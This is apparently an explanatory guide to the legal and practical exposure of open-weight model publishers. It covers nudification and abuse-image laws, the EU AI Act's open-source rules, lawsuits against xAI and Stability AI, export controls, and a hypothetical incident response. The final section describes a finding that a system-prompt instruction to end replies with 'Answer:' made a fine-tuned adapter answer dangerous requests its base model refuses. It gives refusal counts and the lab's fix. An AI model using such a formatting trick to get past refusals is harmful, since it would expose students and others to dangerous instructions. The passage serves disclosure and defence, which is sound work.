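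The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a colleague therefore falls under national criminal law instead. A host that only stores other people's files falls mainly under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, and can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly.

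### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service" from letting a user access, download or use that service to nudify an image. To nudify means to show an intimate part that the original didn't show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the identifiable person depicted.

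Because the law uses the word "download", it comes close to covering adapters. The maker of a nudifying LoRA still controls the page that offers the download, though not the copies other people have already downloaded. If nobody owns trained weights, as Henderson and Lemley suspect, the case would depend on the maker's control of that page.

The maker's best defence is an exemption for tools that require "technical skill", defined as a substantial use of individual skill and judgement in shaping the output. Loading an adapter into an image program takes some knowledge, but installing software isn't shaping the output. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) describes the law's targets as tools that automate the creation of images. On that reading, which a court could reject, an adapter that undresses someone after one typed sentence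 wouldn't qualify for the exemption, even if it took a long time to install.

A host such as Hugging Face also owns a website that offers downloads. But the law does not affect section 230, the federal rule that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is less clear whether that rule protects a host that runs somebody else's nudifying tool on its own computers. The law doesn't penalise the user who makes the image.

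The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so an adapter with 200 unlawful downloads could in theory cost its maker $100 million.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law five days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on 31 July and a longer one on 4 September. xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, which in the judge's view "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, where 197 legislators had voted for the ban and one against.

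Frank left the free speech question undecided, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), so the ruling doesn't establish that the law is constitutional. The state had asked him to dismiss the case, and the federal government had filed a statement comparing the law with federal ones, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). In September the state's motion was still pending and xAI had given notice of an appeal, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

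xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines. A hosted service can do that, at least roughly. The publisher of an adapter can't switch off the copies already in Minneapolis.

### The UK's offence for image generators

Making or possessing a realistic computer-made image of child abuse has long been an offence in the UK, and this includes images made with an AI model. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed extending the law to the tools, with up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply anything "made or adapted" for creating such images, including information in electronic form.

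That wording fits an adapter much better than the EU's "AI system" does, because a LoRA is information in electronic form and training one is a way of adapting a model. The offence would apply to anyone who made the file, passed it on or kept it, even if they never generated an image. The bill protected internet services that store a file without knowing what it is. A general image model would fall outside the definition unless somebody had made or adapted it for this purpose.

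New UK offences often take effect some time after Parliament passes them, so a publisher there should check whether this one is in force and in what form, though a legitimate publisher can decide about such a file without knowing this.

The table compares how far each rule reaches.

| Rule | Maker of the adapter | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Yes, if the adapter is part of a banned AI system; uncertain for a bare file | Mainly through the Digital Services Act | Professional users only |
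| Minnesota's ban | Probably, if the tool needs little skill to use | Possibly, subject to section 230 | No |
| UK offence, as introduced in 2025 | Yes | Only with knowledge of what the file is | Yes, even for possession |

### The class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

These laws regulate the tools directly. A lawsuit in California tests whether older negligence and product liability law applies to a company that released its weights openly.

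The law firm Lieff Cabraser filed its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI (now SpaceXAI) in March 2026 for three plaintiffs from Tennessee. On 7 July the lawyers added two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models. All five plaintiffs allege that people they knew, or people connected to them, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them as minors into abuse images.

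The claims against the two companies rest on different facts. SpaceXAI ran Grok itself, and the plaintiffs allege that it failed to give the authorities information that would have identified an abuser. Stability AI had no such information to give, because people run its models on their own computers or build them into other products. Its connection to the case is an app on a perpetrator's phone that, according to the amended complaint, "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", as Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports.

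The plaintiffs say that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset containing abuse images and released the weights without adequate safeguards. Version 2 of Stable Diffusion had stronger protections, and users complained. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the allegation that the company then rolled back those protections, which helped create a supply of "nudify" apps. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong" and that it has robust safeguards in place.

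NPR cites independent research which found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a more recent model produced a higher proportion of sexual content. These findings are consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but they don't show why the company made its decisions.

The legal claims include negligence, defective design, public nuisance and breaches of federal laws on trafficking and child abuse images. The plaintiffs want damages and better safeguards. They are asking to represent two nationwide classes, one for each company, according to Lieff Cabraser. There seems to be no ruling yet on the claims against Stability AI, so for now they are allegations. (A separate proposed class action in San José concerns only xAI. In that one, the company wants to move the case to Texas because users clicked "Got it" on a notice about its terms, according to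 KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.)

A licence would give a publisher little protection against a claim like this. Section 8 of Apache 2.0 limits the damages that people using the work under the licence can claim from contributors, but a girl whose classmate's relative altered her photograph has never accepted the licence.

If the claims succeed, the publishers most at risk will be those who knew of a workable safeguard and removed it. A court may one day read a small lab's records of its choices, and a note such as "we dropped the filter because users disliked it" would look bad. The remedy is to have a better reason for such decisions and to keep documenting them.

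### How the EU AI Act treats open releases

One of the AI Act's two allowances for free and open-source releases exempts AI systems from most of its rules, unless the system is high-risk, falls under a prohibition, or is one where people must be told that they are dealing with AI. Releasing a nudification app under an Apache licence therefore doesn't exempt it from the Act.

The second allowance is for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Their providers must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. An open-source provider is exempt if it also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

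To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. On a strict reading, a licence that bans any particular use would fail that test, as it fails the Open Source Initiative's definition. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 seem more flexible. They rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use and licences that cap the number of users, but appear to allow narrow, proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights.

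A safety restriction therefore doesn't automatically forfeit the exemption, though a loosely written one might. The lab's alternative licence would be a doubtful case. Its clause about secretly weakened refusals has some connection to safety, but the exam cheating it also restricts poses little threat to the public. Qwen's "Caution" would be harder to defend because it bans offending against socialist core values.

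None of this matters much to the lab unless it counts as a provider of a general-purpose model. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model read. If the 8-billion-parameter base model read 15 trillion tokens, an invented but realistic figure, $C$ is about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and a third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$.

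The adapter cost $300 to train. At $2 an hour, that pays for 150 hours on an A100, which can perform at most about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Training therefore used no more than $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about 1/1,400 of the amount that would make the lab a provider. Merging the adapter into the base model involves no further training, so it wouldn't change the result. The SAEs don't alter the base model and can't generate anything, and the verifier isn't a model.

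The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They are unlikely to take much interest in the lab. They are more likely to look at a company that puts the adapter in a product for marking school exams, because the Act treats some educational uses as high-risk. The duties for high-risk uses would fall mainly on that company and wouldn't start until December 2027.

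### What export controls can reach

Governments can also restrict technology exports. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

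It could do so because it had kept the weights private. If it had published them, the directive would have stopped the official service but not any downloaded copies. US export rules also generally exclude published software and technology, with a few exceptions, so they usually don't cover a public release.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". Computing hardware is one plausible chokepoint, since weights are useless without a machine to run them. Restricting it could slow someone who wants to run a very large model for thousands of users, but wouldn't stop anyone from running an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop. Controls can also cover an unreleased next version, but a government that wants to keep weights from somebody has to act before they go online.

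### After release: one complaint

The lab can't supervise its users, but it can respond to problems. It puts a contact address in each README, and two people read the messages so that one can cover when the other is away. They also watch the discussion pages on Hugging Face, because people who report problems there may not write to the contact address.

Suppose a school technician reports in March that a pupil asked the model how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products, and the model explained, although it refuses the same request without the adapter. The school uses the adapter for homework help, and its system prompt tells the model to end every reply with a line beginning "Answer:".

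Before release, the lab tested refusals without the school's instruction, and the adapted model declined 186 of 200 dangerous requests. When the lab repeats the test with the instruction, the adapted model refuses only 131, while the base model refuses 185. The likely cause is the training, which rewarded the model for solving a problem and writing "Answer:", so a request for that line makes it more likely to solve whatever comes next.

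The lab keeps a log of reports, and this entry eventually reads:

```
report      7
received    2 March, by email, from a school technician
file        adapter 1.0, sha256 7c1e...a940
complaint   answers dangerous requests when told to end with "Answer:"
tested      3 March: refuses 131 of 200 (base model: 185)
decision    3 March: post warning, withdraw 1.0, retrain
closed      12 March: version 1.1 refuses 183 of 200
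```

The public copy of the log leaves out the school's name and the exact requests. If the complaint had been about an image adapter and had included an abusive picture of a child, the lab would have needed to contact the police or a national reporting centre, without copying or forwarding the picture.

It posts a notice on 3 March, nine days before it has a fix:

> We have withdrawn version 1.0 of the adapter. When told to end its replies with "Answer:", a model using this version may answer dangerous requests that the base model refuses. We ask that you not use it with students, and we recommend using the base model without the adapter until we publish a corrected version. The checksum below identifies version 1.0, but a compressed or merged copy will have a different one.

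The lab posts the withdrawal notice at the top of the model card and sends it to the corrections mailing list. The notice is only advice, since Apache 2.0 lets people keep using the copies they have. The lab moves the old file to a labelled archive instead of deleting it, because someone may want to study the fault and the file gives an attacker little extra help.

To make version 1.1, the lab expands the training data with refusals that follow the school's instruction, then repeats all its release tests. The score on the old exam papers falls from 64% to 63%, which seems acceptable. Version 1.1 has its own checksum, and its card describes the changes.

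Programs that load the adapter by name will usually fetch the new version at their next download, but those that specify the old revision won't, and neither will a school computer that is never online. The lab searches Hugging Face for copies and finds six, including one merged into the base model. It can't insist on their removal, because the licence allows them and weak refusals alone don't obviously break the site's rules. It posts the notice on each page and asks the uploaders to update. Four update within a week, and the person with the merged model adds a warning. The sixth never replies, and people keep downloading version 1.0 from that page.
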